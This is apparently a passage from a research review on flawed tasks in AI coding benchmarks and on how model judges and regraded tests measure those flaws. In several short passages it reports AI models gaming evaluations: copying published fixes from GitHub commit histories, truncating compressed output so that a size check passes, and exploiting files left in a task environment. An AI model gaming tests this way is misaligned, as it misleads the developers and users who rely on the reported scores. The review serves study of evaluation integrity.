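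The new name for wide tests classes the mismatch as a fault in the instruction, whereas OpenAI had previously classed it as a fault in the tests. Either can be reasonable. In the SymPy item with three fixes, a builder could remove the tests for the two unmentioned issues or add those issues to the instruction. The defect is the same under either label, so a change between audits in the share of "test" and "instruction" problems may reflect only a change in labeling.

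### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

If all 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken were impossible, no model could score above 66% on SWE-Bench Pro, so models must be passing some of them.

Weak tests explain part of the difference, because they make a task easier. The engineers flagged 9.4% of tasks for weak tests, or about 69. A model that solved all 482 sound tasks and passed these 69 would score 75.4%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass at least 36 of the other 180 broken tasks, or one in five. With the agents' lower counts, the minimum is 26 out of 170. No real model is likely to solve every sound task, so the actual number of broken tasks passed is probably higher.

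Some of these passes may be legitimate, because a model that follows the project's conventions will often make the choice that an overly strict test requires. Aggarwal and Hu found this even for items with strong evidence of fairness. Their judges objected to tests that required a fixed list order and the exact wording of an error message, but nearly all the top systems had passed those items.

Models passed other tasks by looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. Once they blocked access, it solved only 237 of these tasks. The other 114 amount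 to 15.6% of the benchmark. A model that copies the original fix passes even the strictest test, because the developers wrote the test for that fix.

Scores have risen further since the audit. The software company Morph, which collects scores published by model developers, lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model with this score must pass at least 175 of the 249 tasks (70%), even if it solves every other task. Some of the engineers' verdicts may have been too harsh, or models may have become very good at finding or guessing hidden requirements. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so a broken task is a poor measure even when models pass it.

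### What reviewers can't see by reading

A reviewer who only reads an item won't discover that its environment fails on another machine. Epoch AI excludes 16 Verified items for this reason, though models had solved 11 of them in at least one run elsewhere. Model developers have met the same problem and excluded items themselves. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 items and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, so the scores they published for these models covered slightly different sets.

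The instructions for the 2024 review also gave weak tests little attention. OpenAI asked whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests, but didn't ask whether wrong solutions would fail. Developers could report a weak test as another major problem, but noticing one usually requires thinking of a plausible wrong solution and working out that it would pass. The reviewers also had to assume that they could see any images in an issue, which a model that reads only text can't do.

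Tests leave out much of what a project's maintainers care about, such as whether new code is readable and fits the rest of the project. In a study by METR (2026), maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agent-written solutions that passed Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the models can do.

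## Language models as checkers of benchmark items

Human review costs about $100 per item, according to an estimate cited in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026). Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro for about 7 cents per task. At that price, benchmark builders can check every item and repeat the check when a better model comes out. It's less clear how far to trust the results. On SWE-bench Verified, one model audit found severe defects in 4% of tasks, and another flagged 23%.

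### What the model gets and what it must return

An auditing model usually gets an item's instruction and tests, and often the reference solution. Its prompt defines what counts as a defect. The model must give a verdict and cite evidence, such as the line of test code that a correct solution would fail, so that a person can check the verdict quickly.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Auto Benchmark Audit that works on many kinds of benchmark. One agent downloads the benchmark and records where each task's files are. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, then audits one task at a time. It must imagine giving the task's instruction, but not its tests, to five competent developers. If most of them would write solutions that the tests reject, the task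 counts as defective. The agent must read the files before it makes a claim, and must report nothing if they don't support one.

For each finding, the agent describes the problem, lists the files that show it, explains the harm to the evaluation, suggests a fix and rates the severity. A minor issue is a gap that a competent developer can close with some work, although some developers would choose an interpretation that the tests reject. A major issue makes it almost impossible to know what the task requires. The agent reports no finding for a task that is clear but very difficult.

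One major finding concerns a Terminal-Bench task that asks the model to set up Windows 3.11 in an emulator so that other programs can send it key presses. The emulator can receive key presses in several ways, and the instruction doesn't specify one, but the tests use only a connection at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`. The checking agent cited the test code that contains this path and the line of the reference solution that sets up the connection.

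### Reading recorded attempts

Auto Benchmark Audit has two modes. In static mode, the agent reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of models' attempts, including their actions, final solutions and the test output. These records can show that a program is missing or that the tests reject a sensible solution.

The auditor's verdict on a task depends heavily on the evidence it gets. On eight benchmarks that the system audited in both modes, the share of tasks found to have major issues averaged 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode than in static mode. Static mode gave the top rating to only about half of the major issues that trajectory mode identified.

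Failed attempts could also bias the auditor towards attributing a model's mistake to a defect in the task. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found that trajectory mode flagged many tasks that the agent had passed, so it doesn't simply label failed tasks as defective. It could still apply a stricter standard to failed tasks than to passed ones.

Dan and colleagues did the two kinds of reading separately when they revised SWE-Bench Pro. A model first compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, and a person reviewed its flags. This step flagged 161 tasks. Four combinations of model and scaffold then attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. The team eventually repaired or removed 480 tasks, so the two audits together had missed at least 280.

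### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

In a November 2026 study, Aggarwal and Hu look for only one defect, the overspecified test. Their measure, the Spec-Test Coverage Gap, uses a hypothetical case in which several competent developers on the project each solve the problem correctly, knowing the instruction but not the tests or the original code change. The judge has to decide whether the evaluation tests would accept all of their solutions.

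The judges consider only fixes that a competent developer could plausibly write. They must disregard a fix that handles only the exact input in the bug report and leaves the same bug for closely related inputs. They then score the task from 1 to 4. The examples below come from their prompt.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the instruction describes | Clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that a cleared queue is empty |
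| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer | A function rounds 2.5 down instead of up, and the tests also try −2.5 |
| 3 | The tests accept only one of several valid results | The issue requests a clear error message, and the test requires one exact wording |
| 4 | The tests check how the developer wrote the fix | Saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private helper function and expects a question mark |

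Scores of 3 and 4 mean that the task is overspecified, and a single unfair check is enough for such a score. A judge that can describe a reasonable fix that would fail the tests must give at least a 3, even if it expects most developers to do what the tests require.

Before scoring, the judge lists everything the tests require. It marks each requirement as settled by the instruction, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, it describes a reasonable fix that would violate it or explains why there is none. It then returns the score with a short explanation and the test lines that led to that score.

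The item django-13794 shows what such an explanation can contain. Django's `add` template filter returns an empty string when it should join ordinary text to "lazy" text, which Django produces only when needed. A developer could fix this inside the filter. But one evaluation test adds two lazy integers without using the filter, so it fails unless the developer changes the lazy objects themselves.

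Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score each task separately, and the lower score counts, so they flag a task only if both give it a 3 or 4.

The judges receive neither the repository nor the reference solution. A judge shown the reference solution might treat its choices as the only reasonable ones. In a trial on 138 tasks, however, showing the solution changed only 5 of the pair's verdicts, while repeating the original prompt changed 6. The missing repository may be a bigger problem, because existing code can settle a detail that the instruction leaves open.

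### Accuracy on clear cases

To measure the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu collected 344 tasks whose status was already known from other evidence. Of these, 187 were overspecified. This group included 112 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified, for which all three developers had found the issue clear but said that the tests might reject valid fixes. The other 75 were SWE-Bench Pro tasks that another team had later repaired because their tests were too narrow.

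The remaining 157 tasks were Verified items whose tests all three developers had approved. At least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved each task, and the submissions' code changes differed, so the tests evidently accepted more than one fix.

Aggarwal and Hu developed the prompt on 40% of the tasks and tested the final version once on the other 206. The pair of judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 fine ones (4%). It caught 97% of the overspecified tasks from SWE-bench but only 78% of those from Pro. Pro's longer instructions list names and messages that the tests use, so the judges may classify more of each test as specified.

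These results apply to clear cases. Whole benchmarks also contain borderline tasks, and nobody has measured the judges' accuracy on those. The judges also agree with each other less on a whole benchmark. Their Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level) was 0.82 on the 206 test tasks but 0.61 on all of Verified.

The fine tasks are also unusual because almost every strong system solves them. This shows that the systems make the choices the tests expect, but other choices might still be reasonable. Judges may raise more false alarms on hard tasks, which have more details to question. Pro had no comparable set of fine tasks, so the judges' false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown.

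Small differences in this rate have a large effect. If the judges wrongly flag 4% of the sound tasks in Verified, about 16 of their 117 flags are wrong. If they wrongly flag 15% and still catch 89% of the overspecified tasks, more than half of the 117 flags are wrong, and the true share of overspecified tasks is about 11% instead of 23%.

### Flags across Verified and Pro

The pair flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in Pro (35%). Without the 75 Pro tasks already known to be overspecified, the rate for Pro is 31%. Pro's flags are also more severe, with nearly half having a score of 4, compared with a third in Verified.

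These numbers are lower because both judges must agree to flag a task. On Verified, exactly one judge flagged another 87 tasks, and counting those would raise the rate from 23% to 41%.

The top 30 submissions had a resolve rate of 31% on flagged Verified tasks and 88% on the others, which suggests that many of the flags are right. But the time estimates are too rough to rule out that flagged tasks are simply harder. Aggarwal and Hu provide stronger evidence. When they loosened the tests, many solutions that had failed then passed.

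### Auto Benchmark Audit and the maintainers' fixes

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in nine fields. The system found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. In the 5,041 tasks from the 24 coding benchmarks, it found major issues in 14.1% and only minor ones in another 14.2%. Only mathematics had a lower rate of major issues (13.2%), and safety and alignment had the highest (42.2%). The rate varied widely among coding benchmarks. The system found major issues in 1 of 200 tasks from CPRet and 66 of 161 from CLEVER.

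The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed changes to 22 tasks without seeing the audit, so their fixes provided an independent test of its accuracy. The researchers excluded four of these tasks because the maintainers had only adjusted resources or repaired the reference solution. The other 18 tasks contained 21 separate issues.

Trajectory mode, using the older Claude Opus 4.6, identified the exact cause of 14 of the 21 issues, a recall of 67%. Including partial matches raises this to 17, or 81%. Precision, the share of the 24 compared findings that were right, was 58% for exact matches and 71% with partial matches included.

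The true precision is probably higher, because the maintainers may have left some defects in place. The audit also flagged 11 tasks that they hadn't changed. The researchers reviewed 11 findings from 7 of these tasks and judged 8 fully correct. But the audit missed one task's unstated requirement that a database file stay byte-for-byte identical, and files left in another task's environment that allowed a model to cheat.

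The researchers also checked samples of major findings by hand. They fully agreed with 73% of 56 static-mode findings across 12 benchmarks and 92% of 25 trajectory-mode findings on SWE-bench Verified. Roughly one in four of the sampled static findings was at least partly wrong, although the agent had cited evidence for all of them.

### Flagging a task and finding its defect

An auditor can flag a defective task for the wrong reason. For example, a test might require a file name that the instruction never mentions, while the auditor reports a missing library. If researchers only count flags, they will credit the auditor with a correct detection. Anyone who acted on the report would install the library and leave the real defect in place.

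Park (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, built Task Verification Bench from defects that the builders of coding benchmarks acknowledged when they released updated versions. An auditor gets the original task and must name the right cause of the defect. Counting flags without checking the cause overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex, found the right cause of 35% to 60% of the defects, depending on the set of tasks.

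Access to more evidence could make GPT-5.4 worse at checking benchmark items. When it could run the grading software, it tended to attribute a failure to its own code instead of the benchmark. Gemini mostly did not do this. Park concludes that models can help with defects in the text of a task, but that faults in the infrastructure still require human expertise.

The 89% recall in Aggarwal and Hu's study also measures only whether the judges flagged the defective tasks. The judges named the test lines they objected to, but Aggarwal and Hu didn't check whether these were the right ones. The figure is probably less inflated than it would be for judges looking for defects of any kind, because these judges looked for only one kind and every task in the positive group had it.

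Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, did compare causes when they tested their system, BenchGuard. In a single call, a model checks for contradictions between a task's instruction, reference solution, grading program and environment. For example, one scientific data-analysis task requires a list of molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grading program checks for the drug name "Foscarnet". Several rounds of human review had missed this error.

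The model also has to merge findings that a single fix would resolve, and drop those about details that a solver could discover from the files, such as column names. It rates the severity of each finding and its own confidence, but Tu and colleagues warn that these ratings aren't calibrated, so a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such findings are correct.

BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. Because BenchGuard found these defects itself, they can't show how many it misses. BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks and corrected 24 issues. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of the 24 exactly. Together, the five models identified 20, but three or more agreed on only 11.

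Accepting every model's findings catches more issues but creates more work. The five models together reported 383 findings for the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates. Some findings that the experts hadn't reported were useful. For example, all five models reported that a reference solution discarded two samples, which the instruction didn't mention and the experts had left uncorrected.

Recorded attempts had mixed effects in BenchGuard too. On ScienceAgentBench, Opus 4.6 identified 11 confirmed defects when it saw another agent's program, up from 10 without it. On BixBench, where the auditors got only summaries of the attempts, Gemini 3.0 Flash improved considerably but Opus did worse.

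### SPICE and the effect of the prompt

Oliva and colleagues proposed the tool SPICE as a cheaper alternative to manual review. It has a model rate the issue text and the tests on OpenAI's scales, and combines the results of several passes, as Badertdinov and colleagues describe. When rating the tests, the model also sees the reference solution and a map of the repository. On 110 tasks, SPICE agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 87.3% of ratings for issue text and 68.5% of ratings for tests, according to Aggarwal and Hu.

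*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* also reports how many sound tasks SPICE and other tools would discard. It used Python tasks from SWE-bench on which OpenAI's three reviewers had agreed, after removing some that went against OpenAI's criteria. It introduces a rival tool, ExLabel, which compares its verdicts with human labels and stores lessons from its mistakes and successes. For each new task, ExLabel retrieves the three most useful lessons.

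The table shows results for four methods that all used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The counts follow from the reported error rates.

| Method | Unclear issues found (of 18) | Clear issues wrongly flagged (of 282) | Inadequate tests found (of 56) | Adequate tests wrongly flagged (of 109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Codex, exploring the repository | 10 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
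| SPICE | 18 | 81 | 50 | 26 |
| ExLabel | 11 | 7 | 52 | 23 |

SPICE found every unclear issue, but 81 of its 99 flags were wrong. The plain prompt flagged too few test sets, missing 52 of the 56 inadequate ones. The same model flagged 4% of the tasks for their tests with the plain prompt and 46% with SPICE.

A stored lesson corrected the model's verdict on django-15869. The instruction is to mark an old template filter as deprecated, but the test requires a warning with one exact wording. The model first judged the test adequate, then judged it inadequate when given a lesson about tests that impose unstated details. However, the comparison favors ExLabel because its lessons came partly from the same group of reviewers who had labeled the test tasks.

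### Why the rates differ

The table compares estimates for three benchmarks, including some based on human review. Auto Benchmark Audit's figures come from static mode.

| Benchmark | Source | What counts as a defect | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Auto Benchmark Audit | Major issue | 4% |
| | Auto Benchmark Audit | Major or minor issue | 11% |
| | Wang, Xu and He, by hand | Issue and pull request don't match | 14% |
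| | OpenAI's engineers | Serious flaw, among 138 tasks that o3 often failed | At least 16% |
| | Aggarwal and Hu | Tests reject some reasonable fix | 23% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Auto Benchmark Audit | Major issue | 12% |
| | OpenAI | Task is broken | About 30% |
| | Auto Benchmark Audit | Major or minor issue | 31% |
| | Aggarwal and Hu | Tests reject some reasonable fix | 35% |
| | Dan and colleagues | Task needed repair or removal | 66% |
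| Terminal-Bench 2 | Auto Benchmark Audit | Major issue | 6% |
| | Auto Benchmark Audit | Major or minor issue | 27% |
| | Buchanan and colleagues | Any defect in the task | 31% |

Much of the variation comes from how many good developers would have to fail a task for it to count as flawed. Suppose ten developers fix a function that crashes on an empty file. Nine return an empty list, one returns `None`, and the test accepts only the empty list. Aggarwal and Hu's judges must flag the task if returning `None` is reasonable. Auto Benchmark Audit's agent considers whether most developers would fail, so it would report a minor issue at most.

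The estimates also count different defects. Aggarwal and Hu ignore weak tests and broken environments, so their 23% doesn't cover all flawed tasks in Verified. Dan and colleagues' 66% includes faults in the grading setup that an auditor would be unlikely to notice by reading only the instruction and tests.

Two audits with similar rates may still have flagged different tasks. SPICE flagged 143 of 644 tasks from the SWE-Gym training set, and PAIChecker, the tool that Wang, Xu and He built to find mismatches, flagged 281. The two sets shared 78 tasks, not many more than the 62 expected if they were unrelated. Only PAIChecker flagged dask-7305, whose original fix introduced a new bug. SPICE checks for unclear issues and inadequate tests, so it can miss a defective fix.

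The purpose of an audit also affects how strict it should be. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied whether debate between models helps a weaker model recognize wrong answers, so they needed coding tasks whose test results they could treat as the truth. Their audit of BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks (57%) and found the other 494 fair. They eventually improved 768 tasks, including at least 122 that the audit had found fair.

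In that experiment, a single unfair check could cause a correct answer to be labeled incorrect, so even small ambiguities were worth questioning. The 57% doesn't mean that more than half of the tasks are impossible. It also can't be compared directly with Auto Benchmark Audit's 14.1% for coding, which covers other benchmarks and only major issues.

### What a builder can do with a flag

A model's flag is a good reason for a person to review a task. At 27 minutes per rating, having three reviewers rate each of the 500 Verified tasks would take about 675 hours in total, compared with about 158 hours for the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged. The reviewers should also read a random sample of the unflagged tasks to estimate how many defects the models missed.

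The most useful flags describe a specific solution that the tests would wrongly reject. A builder can have someone write that solution and run the tests on it. If it passes, the flag was wrong about that solution. If it fails, a person still has to decide whether the solution is reasonable.

Removing every flagged task without review would cost Verified 26 of its 45 longest tasks, some of which are probably sound.

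Automatic removal is easier to justify for training data, where tasks are plentiful and a false alarm removes only one usable example. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* used ExLabel to filter 5,000 training tasks. A small model trained on successful attempts at the remaining tasks resolved 66.2% of Verified, more than a model trained without the filter.

Builders of a published benchmark can keep disputed tasks and release the flags with the evidence for them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues recommend reporting scores with and without the flagged tasks. They also warn that model developers could leave out selected tasks to inflate their scores, so the rule for exclusion should be public and the same for every model.

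## Regrading the same solutions

Flagging a task as flawed doesn't show how much it distorts the scores. To measure the distortion, researchers change the tests or drop some of the tasks, then regrade solutions that models have already written. Because the solutions stay the same, any change in the scores comes from the changes to the benchmark.

Ordinary results can't separate the effect of corrections from other causes. Suppose a company's model scores 70% on a benchmark in March, and its next model scores 80% on a corrected version in June. The rise may come from the corrections, the new model or luck. If the March solutions score 76% when regraded with the corrected tests, the corrections raised the score for those solutions by 6 points.

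Changing the tests usually moves scores in only one direction. Adding tests to find wrong solutions that passed can only lower scores, and loosening tests to find correct solutions that failed can only raise them, so neither experiment gives a corrected score on its own.

### Adding tests

For a single function, a program can generate new inputs and run the reference solution to get the correct outputs. EvalPlus, a tool from 2023, used this method to build HumanEval+ and MBPP+, stricter versions of two sets of short Python problems. According to *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), EvalPlus showed that stronger tests can expose failures that the original tests miss. Suppose a function should return the second-largest distinct number in a list. A solution that sorts the list and takes the second-to-last entry passes a test with 1, 5 and 3, but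 fails an added test with 5, 5 and 3 because it returns 5 instead of 3.

Basing new tests on the reference solution's behavior works well when the instruction allows only one output for each input. In a repository item, such a test may check details the instruction doesn't require and reject a correct solution.

UTBoost, an early tool for SWE-bench, has a language model write additional test cases. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues cite its finding that 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% in SWE-bench Lite have insufficient tests. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) notes that the added tests also changed the leaderboard rankings.

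PatchDiff generates tests on which a model's solution and the reference solution behave differently. But a solution that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. *TestJack* reports that reviewers could confirm a mistake in only 28.6% of the differing solutions they examined, and could not tell whether most of them were wrong.

### SWE-ABS

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the tests from pull requests in two stages. It first finds code that the fix affects but the tests don't run, and adds tests for it. A language model then writes plausible but wrong solutions, and *SWE-ABS* adds tests that reject them.

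The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified had 11,041 accepted solutions in total. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%), which lowered scores by an average of 73 tasks per submission, or almost 15 percentage points. All 30 submissions changed rank, and the leading one fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Yu and colleagues call all the rejected solutions semantically wrong, which is justified only if every added test checks something the issue requires. *TestJack* argues that SWE-ABS takes its expected results from the reference solution, so its tests can penalize choices that the issue leaves open, such as exact error messages. Some of the 2,184 rejections may therefore be mistaken, and nobody has measured how many.

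### Tests aimed at individual solutions

*TestJack* examines each accepted solution separately. An agent based on GPT-5.5 sets up three copies of the project, one with the model's solution, one with the reference solution and one with no change. It splits the instruction into requirements, looks for any that the model's solution may violate, and writes a test for each suspected mistake. The model's solution must fail the test and the reference solution must pass it. A second agent then rejects the test if it requires something that the instruction doesn't.

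Checking tests against the reference solution exposes those with wrong expected results, and the second agent removes tests that just favor the reference solution. Neither step helps when the reference solution is wrong, because the method discards any test that the reference solution fails.

Two examples come from DeepSWE, whose builders also wrote the tests from scratch. One task asks for a way to assign new values to every second or third element of an array, or to its elements in reverse order. The tests always took the new values from a separate array, so they missed a solution that overwrote values it still needed when a program assigned an array to itself in reverse. In another task, the tests checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. A model's code passed by cutting off the end of the compressed data, which left the file invalid.

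| Benchmark | Accepted solutions | Share overturned | Resolve rate before | Resolve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

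The overall rate of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the solutions. Without it, the rate is 18.6%. DeepSWE's tasks are long, so they probably have more requirements for a solution to miss.

On SWE-bench Verified, *TestJack* overturned 7.6% of accepted solutions and SWE-ABS overturned 19.8%. SWE-ABS regraded 30 public submissions, while TestJack regraded only solutions from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have made fewer mistakes. TestJack's rate may also be lower because it rejects tests that the instruction doesn't support. Separating these explanations would require running both methods on the same solutions.

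*TestJack* did make this comparison on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. SWE-ABS rejected 8.5% of the accepted solutions and caught only a tenth of the ones the individual audits had overturned. SWE-ABS writes its tests before it sees any solution, so it has to predict where models will go wrong.

Because auditing every solution is expensive, a cheaper version of *TestJack* audits a few solutions to each task and runs the resulting tests on the rest. It cost 85% less and found 72% of the solutions that the full audit had overturned. But the full audit had accepted about half of the 1,863 solutions that the cheaper version overturned. *TestJack* attributes the disagreement mainly to underspecified instructions, which make it unclear whether a test from one solution's audit is fair to other solutions. The full audit may also have missed some real mistakes.

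The full audit isn't suited to ranking models because it runs different tests on each solution. One model may lose more points than another only because the agent searched its solutions more successfully. *TestJack* reports no rank changes. A fair ranking would require running every confirmed test on every solution to the same task.

### Loosening tests

Aggarwal and Hu ran the opposite experiment on the 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that both of their model judges had flagged as overspecified. If the flags are right, some solutions that failed are correct and should pass less strict tests.

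The top 30 submissions included 2,434 failed solutions to the flagged tasks. Aggarwal and Hu kept those that failed evaluation tests but no regression tests, which left 2,186 solutions (90%) to 108 of the tasks. On tasks neither judge had flagged, only 51% of the failed solutions failed no regression tests. Solutions that failed flagged tasks therefore rarely broke existing features, as one would expect if many of them were correct.

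Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the tests. It received the issue, the original tests, the reference solution and the judges' objections, but none of the failed solutions, so it couldn't tailor the tests to them. It was instructed to loosen the tests only where the issue doesn't specify the behavior. For example, it could replace a check for an exact error message with a check for the type of error. It could also decline to change the tests if it disagreed with the judges.

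A rewritten set of tests had to pass three checks:

1. At least one evaluation test still fails on the unfixed code. Otherwise, the tests would no longer detect the bug.
2. The reference solution passes all the evaluation and regression tests. This catches mistakes in the rewriting.
3. Solutions that resolved the original task still resolve it. This catches new requirements, which would make the tests stricter in some respect.

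If a check failed, the model received the test output and could try again, up to three attempts in total. It produced valid tests for 93 of the 108 tasks and declined the other 15. The typical rewrite changed 11 lines.

Of the 2,186 solutions that had failed the original tests, 1,331 (61%) passed the new ones. This counts every solution to the 15 declined tasks as a failure. Among solutions to the other 93 tasks, 72% passed. Aggarwal and Hu also reran the original tests and didn't count any solution whose published failure they couldn't reproduce, so flaky tests can't explain the gain.

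Pylint-4661 is an extreme case. The issue asks pylint, a program that checks Python code, to stop storing data in its own folder and follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The original test requires the system's cache folder instead, and none of the 30 submissions resolved the task. With the loosened test, all 30 passed, including one that used the location named in the issue.

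The task in django-11790 is to restore the maximum username length to a login form's HTML. The original test requires the number 255 in an internal field, so it rejects one solution that stored the text "255" there, even though both produce the same HTML. The loosened test checks the HTML, and 22 of the 23 solutions that failed the original test pass it.

### The control experiments

Any test will accept more solutions if loosened enough, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of these, 79 had suitable failed solutions, with 417 solutions in total. They told the model that the tests were fine but to loosen one requirement anyway. 120 solutions (29%) then passed, compared with 61% the first time. The 95% interval for the difference is 14 to 50 percentage points.

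Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 solutions. On the remaining 74 tasks, 8% of the solutions passed. Aggarwal and Hu read a few passing solutions to each of the five tasks. In four tasks, the solutions fixed the case in the issue but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

The forced control therefore shows how easily loosened tests accept wrong solutions, but it doesn't show that 29 of the 61 percentage points are false. The control made the model loosen tests that were probably fair. In the main experiment, the model could decline, and it loosened only requirements that it judged to be open.

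A second control gave Opus the same prompt for both groups, left out the judges' objections, and let it decline to rewrite the tests. Opus declined for all 79 unflagged tasks but rewrote the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged ones, and 49% of the solutions to the flagged tasks then passed. This evidence is limited because Opus was also one of the two judges and may have repeated its earlier verdicts. The groups were also easy to tell apart, since the experiment left out the 87 tasks that only one judge had flagged.

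Difficulty doesn't explain the result, although harder tasks might also produce more near misses. Among tasks that none of the 30 submissions had resolved, 73% of the regraded solutions to flagged tasks passed the loosened tests, compared with none of the 30 solutions to unflagged tasks.

### Why the gains are upper bounds

If every newly passing solution counted, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks. The median gain would be 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points, and 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank. The table shows some of the largest changes.

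| Submission | Tasks before | Gain | Tasks after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 394 | 45 | 439 | 3 → 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 | 54 | 438 | 6 → 2 |
| Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 41 | 437 | 1 → 3 |
| EPAM with Claude Sonnet 4 | 384 | 38 | 422 | 6 → 10 |
| mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 | 359 | 60 | 419 | 23 → 14 |
| JoyCode | 373 | 33 | 406 | 14 → 24 |

Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound because a solution that passes a loosened test may still be wrong. The three checks ensure that the tests still detect the original bug and accept known solutions, but not that they still reject an incomplete fix. For example, the loosened test for pylint-4661 accepts almost any full path that contains the program's name. A solution that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would pass, although the issue doesn't support that choice.

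The bound applies only to the flagged tasks. Some of the 87 tasks that only one judge flagged may also reject correct solutions, and the experiment gave no credit for those.

The scores could also be too high. In SWE-ABS, stricter tests lowered the average resolve rate of 30 submissions from about 74% to 59%. Looser tests in the other study raised a similar average to 83%, though its 30 submissions weren't exactly the same. The 24-point range between the regraded averages is much wider than the 8.6-point gap between the 1st and 30th submissions.

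If both corrections were entirely right, they would partly cancel out and lower the average by about 6 points. But a solution that passes the loosened tests might fail the tests that SWE-ABS added. To find the net effect, someone would have to combine the fair requirements from both sets and regrade every solution, whether it originally passed or failed.

### Dropping flagged tasks

Dropping tasks is simpler than changing tests because it needs only the published result for each task. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks that Auto Benchmark Audit had flagged after reading recorded attempts. They report that average performance rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. The leading system on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%.

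Those averages come from dropping every flagged task, including those with only minor issues. Dropping only the tasks with major issues raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by about 5 points on average.

The published percentages imply that the broader filter removed about 100 of the 500 tasks and that the leading system had passed about a third of those removed. Some of these tasks may have been hard rather than unfair, so the gain doesn't show that the system deserved a higher score. Loosened tests are better evidence, because a specific solution has to pass them.

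The choice of filter also affects the ranking. Warp, a coding agent, ranked 11th on SWE-bench Verified. It rose to 4th when the researchers dropped all flagged tasks but fell to 15th when they dropped only those with major issues. With all flagged tasks dropped, the systems in 4th to 15th place were within 0.8 points of each other, or about three tasks. The top three systems kept their places under both filters.

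Terminal-Bench 2 is a more informative case because several entries run the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in different scaffolds. In the original ranking, the scaffolds ForgeCode and Terminus-KIRA scored 81.8% and 74.7%. Without the flagged tasks, they scored 88.2% and 88.4%. ForgeCode's 7-point lead therefore came entirely from tasks with disputed instructions, environments or tests. Rescoring can't show whether ForgeCode was better at inferring unstated requirements or had some other advantage on those tasks.

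### Which rank changes exceed chance

The number of submissions that change rank is a poor measure of how much a correction matters. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, 28 of 30 submissions changed rank, but most moved only a few places because their scores had been so close. The rank correlation between the old and new orders, calculated from the paper's table, is about 0.87.

This largely explains why other corrections appear to leave rankings intact. After maintainers repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new versions across 19 agents. Individual scores changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places. The correlation across a whole leaderboard can be high even when neighboring agents often swap places.

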